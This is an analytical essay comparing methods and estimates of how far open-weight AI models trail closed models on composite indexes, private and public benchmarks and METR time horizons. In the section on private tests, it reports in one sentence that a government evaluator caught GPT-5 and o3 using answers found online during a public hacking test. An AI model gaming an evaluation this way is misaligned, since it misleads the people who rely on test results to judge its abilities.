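A lag in days depends much less on the scale, because Raschka's rule uses scores only to check whether one model's is at least as high as another's. The lag stays the same under any change to the scale that keeps the models in order. If Artificial Analysis squared every score on the Progress Index, the distance between Kimi and Fable 5.2 would go from 31 points to 21,855, but Kimi would still have been 93 days behind on 3 December. Days also form a proper interval scale. Lewis's objection to distances therefore does not affect Raschka's main figures.

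### What can change the order

The order of the models is open to dispute, however. Any sensible index will rank one model above another if it beats it on every test, but when each wins some tests, the order depends on which tests the index includes and how it weights them. Kimi K3.1 Pro led GPT-6 Astra by two points until Artificial Analysis switched to version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index a few days later, which put Kimi 11 points behind. The Progress Index may be less prone to such reversals, because it does not simply replace one average with another. The newsletter Interconnects complained that the Intelligence Index squeezes "far too many error bars, stories, and weaknesses into one metric", and the complaint applies to any composite index.

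Item response theory also gives some tests more influence than others. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they make their mistakes on questions with different slopes. Suppose that one model scores 60% on WeirdML and 40% on ARC-AGI, and another scores the reverse. Both average 50%, and the two benchmarks are equally difficult. If the results are equally noisy, the second model will still get the higher ability estimate, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope and its scores therefore provide more information about a model's ability. This weighting is statistically defensible, but it may not suit a buyer who cares about the skills WeirdML tests.

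*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones instead of a single number. Raschka's method would adapt easily to this approach. One would find the first proprietary model to complete a well-defined task and count the days until an open-weight model did the same.

Errors in the scores can also put two closely scored models in the wrong order. Epoch gives each model a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain its true capability nine times out of ten if the assumptions hold. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* accounts for this uncertainty in its own measurement of the lag by counting back to the last date on which the best proprietary model was "not significantly better" than the best open-weight one. This is reasonable, but it means that less certain scores produce a shorter lag, because more proprietary models count as equal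 to the open-weight one.

Raschka's rule treats a score of 337 as exact. With margins of error, he could have drawn a plausible value for every score, worked out the lag, and repeated this a few thousand times. The results would probably fall on a few separate values rather than form a neat range around one figure, because the reference date can only be a day when a proprietary model came out. Suppose Fable 5 matched or beat Ergo in 70% of the draws, and Fable 5.1 was the first to do so in the rest. Ergo's lag at release would then have a 70% chance of being 175 days and a 30% chance of being 91, and the average of 150 days would not be a possible lag.

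## Other estimates from composite indexes

Raschka was not the first to measure the lag with a composite index. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Epoch AI measured it twice this way, two bloggers used scores from Artificial Analysis, and SemiAnalysis used a separate set of tests for each period. Their estimates range from about two months to almost ten, and those for one open-weight model differ by a factor of nearly three.

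### Epoch AI's two estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline rounded the estimate to three months. Epoch plotted the open and closed frontiers on the ECI and measured the horizontal distance between them at every score both had reached. The average vertical distance was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

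An average over scores weights each stretch of the chart by the number of points it covers, not by how long it lasted. If open models took 12 months to match one stretch of two points and 2 months to match the next eight, the average would be 4 months, even though the slow stretch took up most of the time. The real record was just as uneven. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B drew level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model of summer 2024, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

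Both cases depend on a tolerance for near-ties. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with 125 points against 126, and Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 128.1 against 130.0. Raschka's rule has no such tolerance, so it would have matched Llama with a weaker model than Sonnet, such as GPT-4o, which had 128.4. That fits the match inferred from his lag of 71 days.

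For its second estimate, Epoch AI averaged over days instead of scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. To test for significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted the closed model as significantly better unless the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.

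This standard is generous, since an open model can score lower than the closed model in 19 out of 20 refits and still count as level with it. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure is more comparable to Raschka's, because he also compares scores without allowing for uncertainty. But none of his five releases falls within Epoch's period.

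Epoch also found an average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which makes even six months look short. Epoch likens this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Much of the discrepancy arises because the frontier rises in steps. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model at the end of the period, had 151.6 points, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). By 28 May, 294 days had passed since GPT-5's release, but only 191 since Gemini 3 Pro's. Epoch's method, like Raschka's, measures the lag of an open model in this position from the later date.

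Epoch noted that the new lag was slightly larger than the old one, but this is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the method of averaging had changed and four months lies well inside the earlier interval. Missing scores also affected both estimates. In October 2025, Epoch did not yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, and it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. In May 2026, its table had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Leaving out a strong open model can only lengthen the measured lag. By 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, the ECI gap had fallen to the five points that Mozilla reported.

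### Old models on new tests

In June 2026, yaroslavvb published a chart using almost exactly Raschka's rule. From 324 open-weight models, yaroslavvb kept the 23 that had beaten every earlier open model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to a low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. The chart has no margins of error.

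The peak is suspicious because the chart matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, a weaker model on the ECI, from March 2024. In Epoch's ECI table of October 2025, DeepSeek V3 is more than five points ahead of Claude 3 Opus and also ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first closed model above it on the ECI was o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024. Under the same rule, DeepSeek V3 was therefore 105 days (about three and a half months) behind on the ECI, compared with 297 days on the Intelligence Index.

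The most likely reason is that the tests in version 4.1 are too hard for models from 2023 and 2024, so much of their order is due to chance. Yaroslavvb had to remove one model, Solar Mini, by hand because its score put it above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, all stronger models of the time.

Luck does not simply blur the lags of old models. It makes them longer, because the rule looks for the earliest closed model that reached a score. Suppose a test has 200 questions, a new open model can answer 5% of them on average, and five older closed models can each answer 4%. The open model is better than all five. Yet at least one of them will equal or beat its score roughly two times in three, and the rule will then count from that model's release. *How far behind are open models?* describes this as a winner's curse, which could favour closed models if testers run more of them. The effect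 fades as scores rise from the floor, so it can produce a shrinking lag even if open models are not catching up at all. (Some of the difference may be real. Claude 3 Opus could have been better than DeepSeek V3 at the kinds of work that version 4.1 emphasises.)

One reader who saw a chart of this kind on Twitter thought the Intelligence Index was too crude, redid the calculation with the ECI, and got a noticeably different curve. The reader was puzzled that the lag collapsed at the end of the original chart, and suspected this happened because the Intelligence Index does not use a logistic curve. That can't be the whole explanation, because a logistic curve changes the distances between scores but not their order. The different choice and weighting of tests is a more likely cause. The ECI version also lacked GLM-5.2, which Epoch had not yet scored.

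### The line that reached zero on 3 December

Dborin (2026), a founder of the company Doubleword, was prompted by the same kind of chart to extrapolate the trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin used the Intelligence Index to measure, for each date, how much earlier the closed frontier had been at the open frontier's level. This lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December 2026.

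Raschka happened to publish his analysis the same day, finding the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He used a different scale, but there was still a lag on the Intelligence Index too. Willison noted that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on that index. Kimi would therefore have been matched with Opus 5.5, which is newer than Fable 5.1, the model in Raschka's calculation, so the lag would have been shorter than his.

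Dborin treated the forecast as a joke and repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The trend line for the average lag was almost completely flat, at just under five months throughout. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on coding, but grew moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

Much of the decline in the headline index therefore came from coding, which is commercially important but only one ability. The flat line is also limited, because its average of just under five months fits neither coding, where open models had almost caught up, nor the tests on which they were falling further behind. Old models also score near the minimum on some of the individual benchmarks, which would lengthen the early lags on those benchmarks, just as on the index.

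The floor probably steepened Dborin's line too. If the lag in December 2024 was 3.5 months, as the ECI estimates for DeepSeek V3, rather than 9.8, it was about the same as the 3.4 months yaroslavvb found for GLM-5.2 eighteen months later. A line between those two points would be almost flat. The comparison mixes two indexes, so it proves little about the true trend, but it shows how much the forecast depended on the oldest and least reliable scores.

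The projected date depends almost as much on the newest scores. On yaroslavvb's chart, a line from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches zero in September 2026, but a line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2, which came out less than two months after V4 Pro, reaches zero in late March 2027. Dborin's fit used more points and would have been steadier, but such data can't support a forecast as exact as a calendar date.

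There was also no reason for the lag to keep falling at a constant rate. The same line that reached zero in December 2026 would have put open models months ahead of closed ones by the end of 2027. That could happen, but open developers would have to achieve results before other companies instead of matching them afterward, and a record of matching them faster is little evidence that they can.

### A new set of tests for each period

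To avoid judging old models by new tests, SemiAnalysis divided the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agentic work (since 2025), in which models use tools to carry out long tasks. The benchmarks for the first era covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Those for the third covered command-line work, web research, customer service in banking, and software engineering. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself and served the open models with the software and hardware in use when the models were released.

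Unlike Raschka, SemiAnalysis counted forward, from the closed model that opened an era until an open model beat it. The main results were:

- In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.
- In the second, DeepSeek-R1 began 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek's updated version of R1 made up the difference in May 2025, 8.5 months after the launch of o1-preview.
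- In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

SemiAnalysis concluded that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era and called the trend "remarkably consistent". The evidence for this is thin. There are only three eras, and the fall from 8.5 months is close to half if the agentic era starts with Opus 4.5 but less than a third if it starts with GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because most experts did, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests.

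The more useful idea is that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If this is right, a trend line through several cycles will depend heavily on where in a cycle it begins and ends. Dborin's line began shortly before o1-preview started one cycle and ended when open models had already caught up with the first leaders of the next.

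SemiAnalysis says its scores for the third era overstate the performance of open models. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Kimi K3's lag counted from Fable 5 would be 48 days, about half of Raschka's 95.

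### How much comes from the rule and how much from the data

| Source | Index | Period | Rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | May 2024 to December 2026 | Back to the first closed model with an equal or higher score | 64 to 175 days at release; 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over scores; near-ties count as equal | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
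| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | January to May 2026 | Average over days; near-ties count as equal | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | January to May 2026 | Average over days; open model must score higher | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 2023 to June 2026 | Same as Raschka's, for each record-setting open model | 9.8 months at the peak, 2.2 at the lowest, 3.4 at the end |
| Dborin | Intelligence Index | To June 2026 | Back to when the closed frontier stood at the same level; straight line through the lags | Falling, to reach zero on 3 December 2026 |
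| Dborin | 18 separate benchmarks | To June 2026 | Same, averaged over the benchmarks | Just under 5 months, nearly flat |
| SemiAnalysis | A different composite for each era | 2022 to August 2026 | Forward from a leading closed model until an open one beats it | 8.5 months in the second era; 4.8 and 6 in the third |

Epoch's two estimates for 2026 use the same scores, so the two-month difference between them comes entirely from the rule. Dborin's two lines differ only in the data, as do the two lags for DeepSeek V3. For DeepSeek V3, changing the data has a larger effect than any change of rule in the table.

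Raschka counted back 130 days from DeepSeek's R1 to the launch of o1-preview, and *How far behind are open models?* gives the same gap, 4.3 months. SemiAnalysis counted forward from the o1-preview launch and got about 258 days. Its estimate is 128 days longer because R1 had caught up on the Progress Index but not on the benchmarks SemiAnalysis chose, so DeepSeek needed a second release. The direction of counting doesn't contribute to the difference, since both intervals start at the same launch.

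The estimated lag depends on how an index ranks the closed models as well as on the open model's score. Yaroslavvb matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 66 days earlier, which means that no older closed model in the data had reached V4 Pro's score. On the ECI, several models older than Sonnet 4.6 outscore it, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If an open model released on the same day as V4 Pro exactly equalled Sonnet 4.6 on the ECI, its lag would therefore be measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release or an earlier one, and would be at least 157 days.

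The two indexes still ranked the leaders differently in October. Willison reported that Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were tied on the Intelligence Index. On the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra shared first place with Opus 5.5, ahead of Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. An open model that tied with Fable 5.1 on both indexes would therefore have caught up with Astra on the Intelligence Index but not on the ECI.

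## Tests whose questions are kept private

All the indexes compared so far rely at least partly on benchmarks whose questions anyone can download. A common objection is that such benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are, so the measured lag is too short.

### How familiar questions shorten a lag

The simplest cause is contamination, when a model recalls a benchmark's answers from its training data. But developers can also tune a model for a test without using its questions. Much recent training uses environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. If a developer builds or buys an environment that resembles a well-known test, its model will score higher on that test but may be only slightly better overall.

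In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) says that leading American developers pay huge sums for new environments, which the companies following them, often Chinese, buy later at a steep discount. He expects the Chinese developers to keep up as long as someone can build an environment that mirrors a test in the Intelligence Index. He also presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American developers do, because they want to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone, since their models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. Zvi Mowshowitz was more sceptical of Kimi K3. After correcting for its "overperformance on benchmarks" in *On Kimi K3*, he was unsure whether it was any better than a model of its size should be.

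An inflated score shortens the measured lag because it matches the open-weight model with a later closed one. If familiarity with the tests had added 14 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, its real score would equal Amazon Ergo's. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then be matched with Claude Fable 5 instead of Fable 5.1, and its lag at release would be 148 days instead of 64.

This could happen even if open and closed developers were equally careful. The open-weight model in any such comparison comes out later, so the questions have had more time to spread through the web pages that developers train on.

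Closed models can also benefit when a test's questions are public. On a public hacking test, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation caught OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 using answers they had found online, and no other model in the comparison did this. If every model gains equally, the order of the scores and the lag stay the same, but if an older closed model gains more than the open-weight one, the measured lag is too long.

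### Eight private benchmarks and nine public ones

Private tests, which withhold their questions or answers from the public, offer a check on public ones. The most direct comparison is *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 benchmarks. The eight private ones included FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). The nine public ones included GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench.

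For each benchmark, the study set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. It then measured the lag between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. This produced about 110 usable lags, each dated to the open model's release.

Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. By contrast, yaroslavvb's chart, based on the Intelligence Index, shows it shrinking over the same period. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth was real.

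These lags are not directly comparable with Raschka's. The study records a lag for every threshold that a model is the first open model to cross, while Raschka records only the time since a closed model first reached the open model's full score. Suppose closed models set records of 35% in January, 45% in April and 55% in July, and no open model has passed 28%. In October, an open model scores 52%. By Raschka's rule it is three months behind, since the July model was the first to reach 52%. The study would record lags of nine, six and three months, which average six. The study's method therefore tends to give longer lags even on public tests. The difference of about four months between the lags on private and public benchmarks is more informative, because the study measured both in the same way.

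Few benchmarks have tested every important model. The study rejected a threshold if a missing model would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag substantially. It also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the human authors overruled it several times, always to accept a lag that it had rejected.

One commenter objected that the private tests had hardly covered recent open models. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. The newest one with an official ARC-AGI-2 score was Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro had come out in April, and CAISI had measured it at 46% on ARC-AGI-2. The study left this result out because CAISI ran the test differently, and its scores for two closed models were about six points below the official ones. One of the study's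 authors agreed that an official score at about that level would pair V4 with three closed models from November 2025, for lags of about five months each, and perhaps with an older one, for a lag of eight or nine months. The author said that such scores could affect the results, and had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far.

The private and public benchmarks also differed in ways that have nothing to do with secrecy:

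- Four of the nine public benchmarks relied largely on scores that developers or other contributors had submitted, often under different settings. On a fifth, Humanity's Last Exam, every open model's crossing came from a self-reported score. Developers tend to choose favourable settings, which would shorten the public lag.
- People who run private tests often send them to open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score, which would lengthen the private lag.
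- OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC's testers send their questions to closed models through the developers' own services. Either could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the private lag.
- All three benchmarks that the study classed as reasoning were private. Open models may simply be weaker at reasoning.

All of these would widen the difference between the two groups, so the four months probably overstate the effect of privacy. But the study also suggests, as speculation, that developers also train on tasks resembling the private tests, which would make the gap in everyday work even larger than 8 to 10 months.

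### From 3 points to 12

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index with version 5.0, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, fell from 55 to 46. Private tests made up 60% of the new version. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already doubled their share to 40% in September "to prevent gaming".

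The results on individual tests mostly count against the explanation that Kimi had relied on familiar questions and lost its advantage when private ones replaced them, although the timing suggests it.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Highest closed score | Open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | Private | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |
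| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | Private | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | Public | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work) | Public | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Public | 10% | Below 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |

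The widest gaps are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis links to public copies of both in its methodology. Opus 5.5 beat Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 59%. Each test adds its weight multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores to the overall gap. These two public tests have a quarter of the weight but account for nearly 7 points of the 12-point overall gap (0.10 × 31 + 0.15 × 25 = 6.85). The private FrontierCode and CritPt tests also have a quarter of the weight and account for at least 4 points.

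Version 5.0 was also harder than its predecessor, and more of it was agentic. FrontierCode gives a code change no credit if it fails any check that would make the project's maintainer reject it. Terminal-Bench-Science lets a model take up to 1,000 steps on a research task and passes the model only if every part of the result is correct. Artificial Analysis cut CritPt from 70 questions to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

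Removing easy questions from a test widens the gap in points between two models, even if the models haven't changed. On the 40 hard CritPt questions, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi 45%, a difference of 16 points. If both also solved the 30 easier questions, the difference over all 70 would be 9 points.

Coding provides the best evidence that Kimi's developers tuned it for known tests. Kimi beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public. On FrontierCode, which is private, the best open-weight model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 18 points behind Opus 5.5, so Kimi trailed Opus by at least that much. But the two tests reward different things, and Kimi may simply be better at solving self-contained problems in a terminal than at writing code that a maintainer would accept. The closed developers could also have tuned their models for Terminal-Bench.

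The lag in days may have changed much less than the gap in points. On version 4.3, only Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi. On version 5.0, GPT-6 Astra also scored higher, with 57, and Artificial Analysis had published its results by 3 September. Kimi's weights were released at least 62 days after those results, close to the 64-day lag that Raschka found. The lag would be longer if a closed model from earlier in the summer also reached 46 on the new version.

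### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, one of the longest estimates for a recent model. CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, were private. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI hosted the model itself on rented processors, which avoids the problem of faulty hosting, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

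CAISI combined the results using a simple form of item response theory in which every question has the same slope. On its published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On any given task, Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times. DeepSeek performed at a similar level to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

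DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks it reported, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. Yaroslavvb's chart put the same model 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's scores by test show which benchmarks account for its longer estimate.

| Field | Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
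|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software | PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
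| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the two private tests and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from difficult challenges on a public training site.

The estimated lag therefore depends heavily on a few of these nine tests. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond count for a fifth each and PortBench for a tenth, which together is half the weight. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond from only a sample of the challenges. The mathematics tests count for another fifth, but they hardly help to tell the leading models apart because those models get nearly everything right. A different but equally reasonable choice of fields could have given a noticeably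 shorter lag.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), used a different set of tests. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That made the lag about six months instead of eight, but the results omitted ARC-AGI-2, leaving PortBench as the only private test of capability. Yaroslavvb had put GLM-5.2 just 3.4 months behind. One private test among nine is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates, so the choice and weighting of the public tests must have mattered too.

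Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The same tests raise a similar doubt about a closed model. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score on the public SWE-Bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%, while its score on the private PortBench rose only from 60% to 61%. Critics of open-weight developers would expect this pattern from those developers' models, but here it appears in Anthropic's. The margin of error for Opus 4.8 on PortBench is four points either way, so there may have been a modest real gain that the score doesn't show. Measured by the odds of success, GLM-5.2 was about as far behind Opus 4.8 on the public test as on the private one.

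### What this means for Raschka's figures

Part of the difference between these estimates and Raschka's comes from timing. He gives no lags for models released between January 2025 and July 2026, when both models CAISI tested came out. The LessWrong study also predates Kimi K3. Its estimate of 8 to 10 months and the 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro could both be right if open-weight developers narrowed the gap over the summer.

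In the LessWrong study, lags on private benchmarks were about 1.8 times as long as on public ones. Applying that ratio to Raschka's range of roughly two to six months gives roughly four to eleven months, which is a rough upper limit on how much private tests would lengthen the lag. The real correction is probably a good deal smaller, because the study's private benchmarks also differed from the public ones in subject and in who ran them. The results from version 5.0 suggest that hard, unfamiliar tasks hurt open-weight models at least as much as secret questions do.

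The Progress Index is exposed to the same problem. Artificial Analysis describes the index as an estimate across its evaluations, which include many public tests, and does not say that the public ones are excluded. Item response theory offers some protection if each test is given its own slope, because a test whose results disagree with the others then gets a flatter slope and less influence. But if a developer tunes for many public tests at once, their results will agree with one another, and the improvement will be counted as ability. Zhu found that removing suspect benchmarks barely changed the order of the models, which is reassuring for a calculation that depends on order. However, that audit compared release periods, not open and closed models.

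Artificial Analysis could test this by refitting the Progress Index on only its private tests and checking whether Kimi K3.1 Pro still matches Fable 5.1. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, points out that developers know far more about raising scores than anyone does about building meaningful tests, so even a private index would need regular replacement. The check would also work only for recent models. When Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 came out, the standard tests were public ones such as MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, and today's private tests may be too hard to distinguish between models from that time.

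## Tests of single abilities

An overall lag averages over abilities in which open-weight models have caught up and others in which they are far behind. By Raschka's measurement, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. But it took first place in blind votes on website code when it came out in July 2026, so it had no lag in that ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports early results on FrontierMath, a private test of advanced mathematics, that put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. By Raschka's rule, its lag in mathematics was therefore at least seven months.

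The other results below come from Mozilla's report, which relied mostly on tests the developers ran themselves. Two of the tests use Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons.

| Ability | Test | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Website code | Frontend Code Arena | First place, with 1679 Elo |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Software engineering | FrontierSWE | 81.2, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5 |
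| Professional office work | GDPval-AA v2 | 92 Elo below Claude Fable 5 |
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro |

On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point lead means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

Since the lag varies this much, a developer can make a model look more or less advanced by choosing which tests to report. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Of the 35 tests, 24 covered vision or agentic work, by scaling01's count, and none covered hacking or very long texts.

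### Long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model usually takes much less. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates this number. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every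 time on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It reports that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. It also reports that the closed horizon is 1.74 times as long as the open one, which matches a lag of 4.4 months at the closed models' doubling time (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74). At the open models' doubling time, the ratio would be 2.19.

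This check supports the labels but doesn't prove them correct. If Mozilla's 4.4 months were instead the time open models need to reach the current closed level, the same arithmetic would assign the 5.5-month figure to the open models. Scaling01 also says the horizon of AI models doubles about every four months, which is much closer to Mozilla's figure for open models than to the one for closed models.

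With the labels as printed, the doubling times imply that the lag shrinks by about 0.4 months every month and reaches zero in the summer of 2027. If the labels were swapped, the lag would be growing.

There is little data on open models to support either trend. METR's log of updates, which runs to May 2026, lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some of Alibaba's Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added last, in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so Mozilla's ratio would give the best open-weight model about seven hours, but the log has no open model from 2026 to check this against.

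An older result suggests that the lag has shrunk less than Mozilla's doubling times imply. Extending those doubling times backward puts open models about ten months behind in mid-2025. But METR tested DeepSeek's models from that time and found them similar to the leading models of late 2024, a lag closer to six to eight months.

Part of the apparent catching up could also come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If open models crossed the easier range later than closed ones,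 as trailing models would be expected to, their horizon could have doubled faster for a while even if their ability improved no faster.

Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla advocates open models and that its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. I would give the advocacy little weight, since the estimate is close to Epoch AI's four-month average. But the two doubling times are much weaker evidence than the lag.

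Better data on the newest models will be hard to get. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its measurements above 16 hours are still unreliable. Once closed models pass that point, the test can't show how far ahead they are. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track were also getting harder to measure.

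### Spatial reasoning

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported results from a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photos of furniture assembly. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

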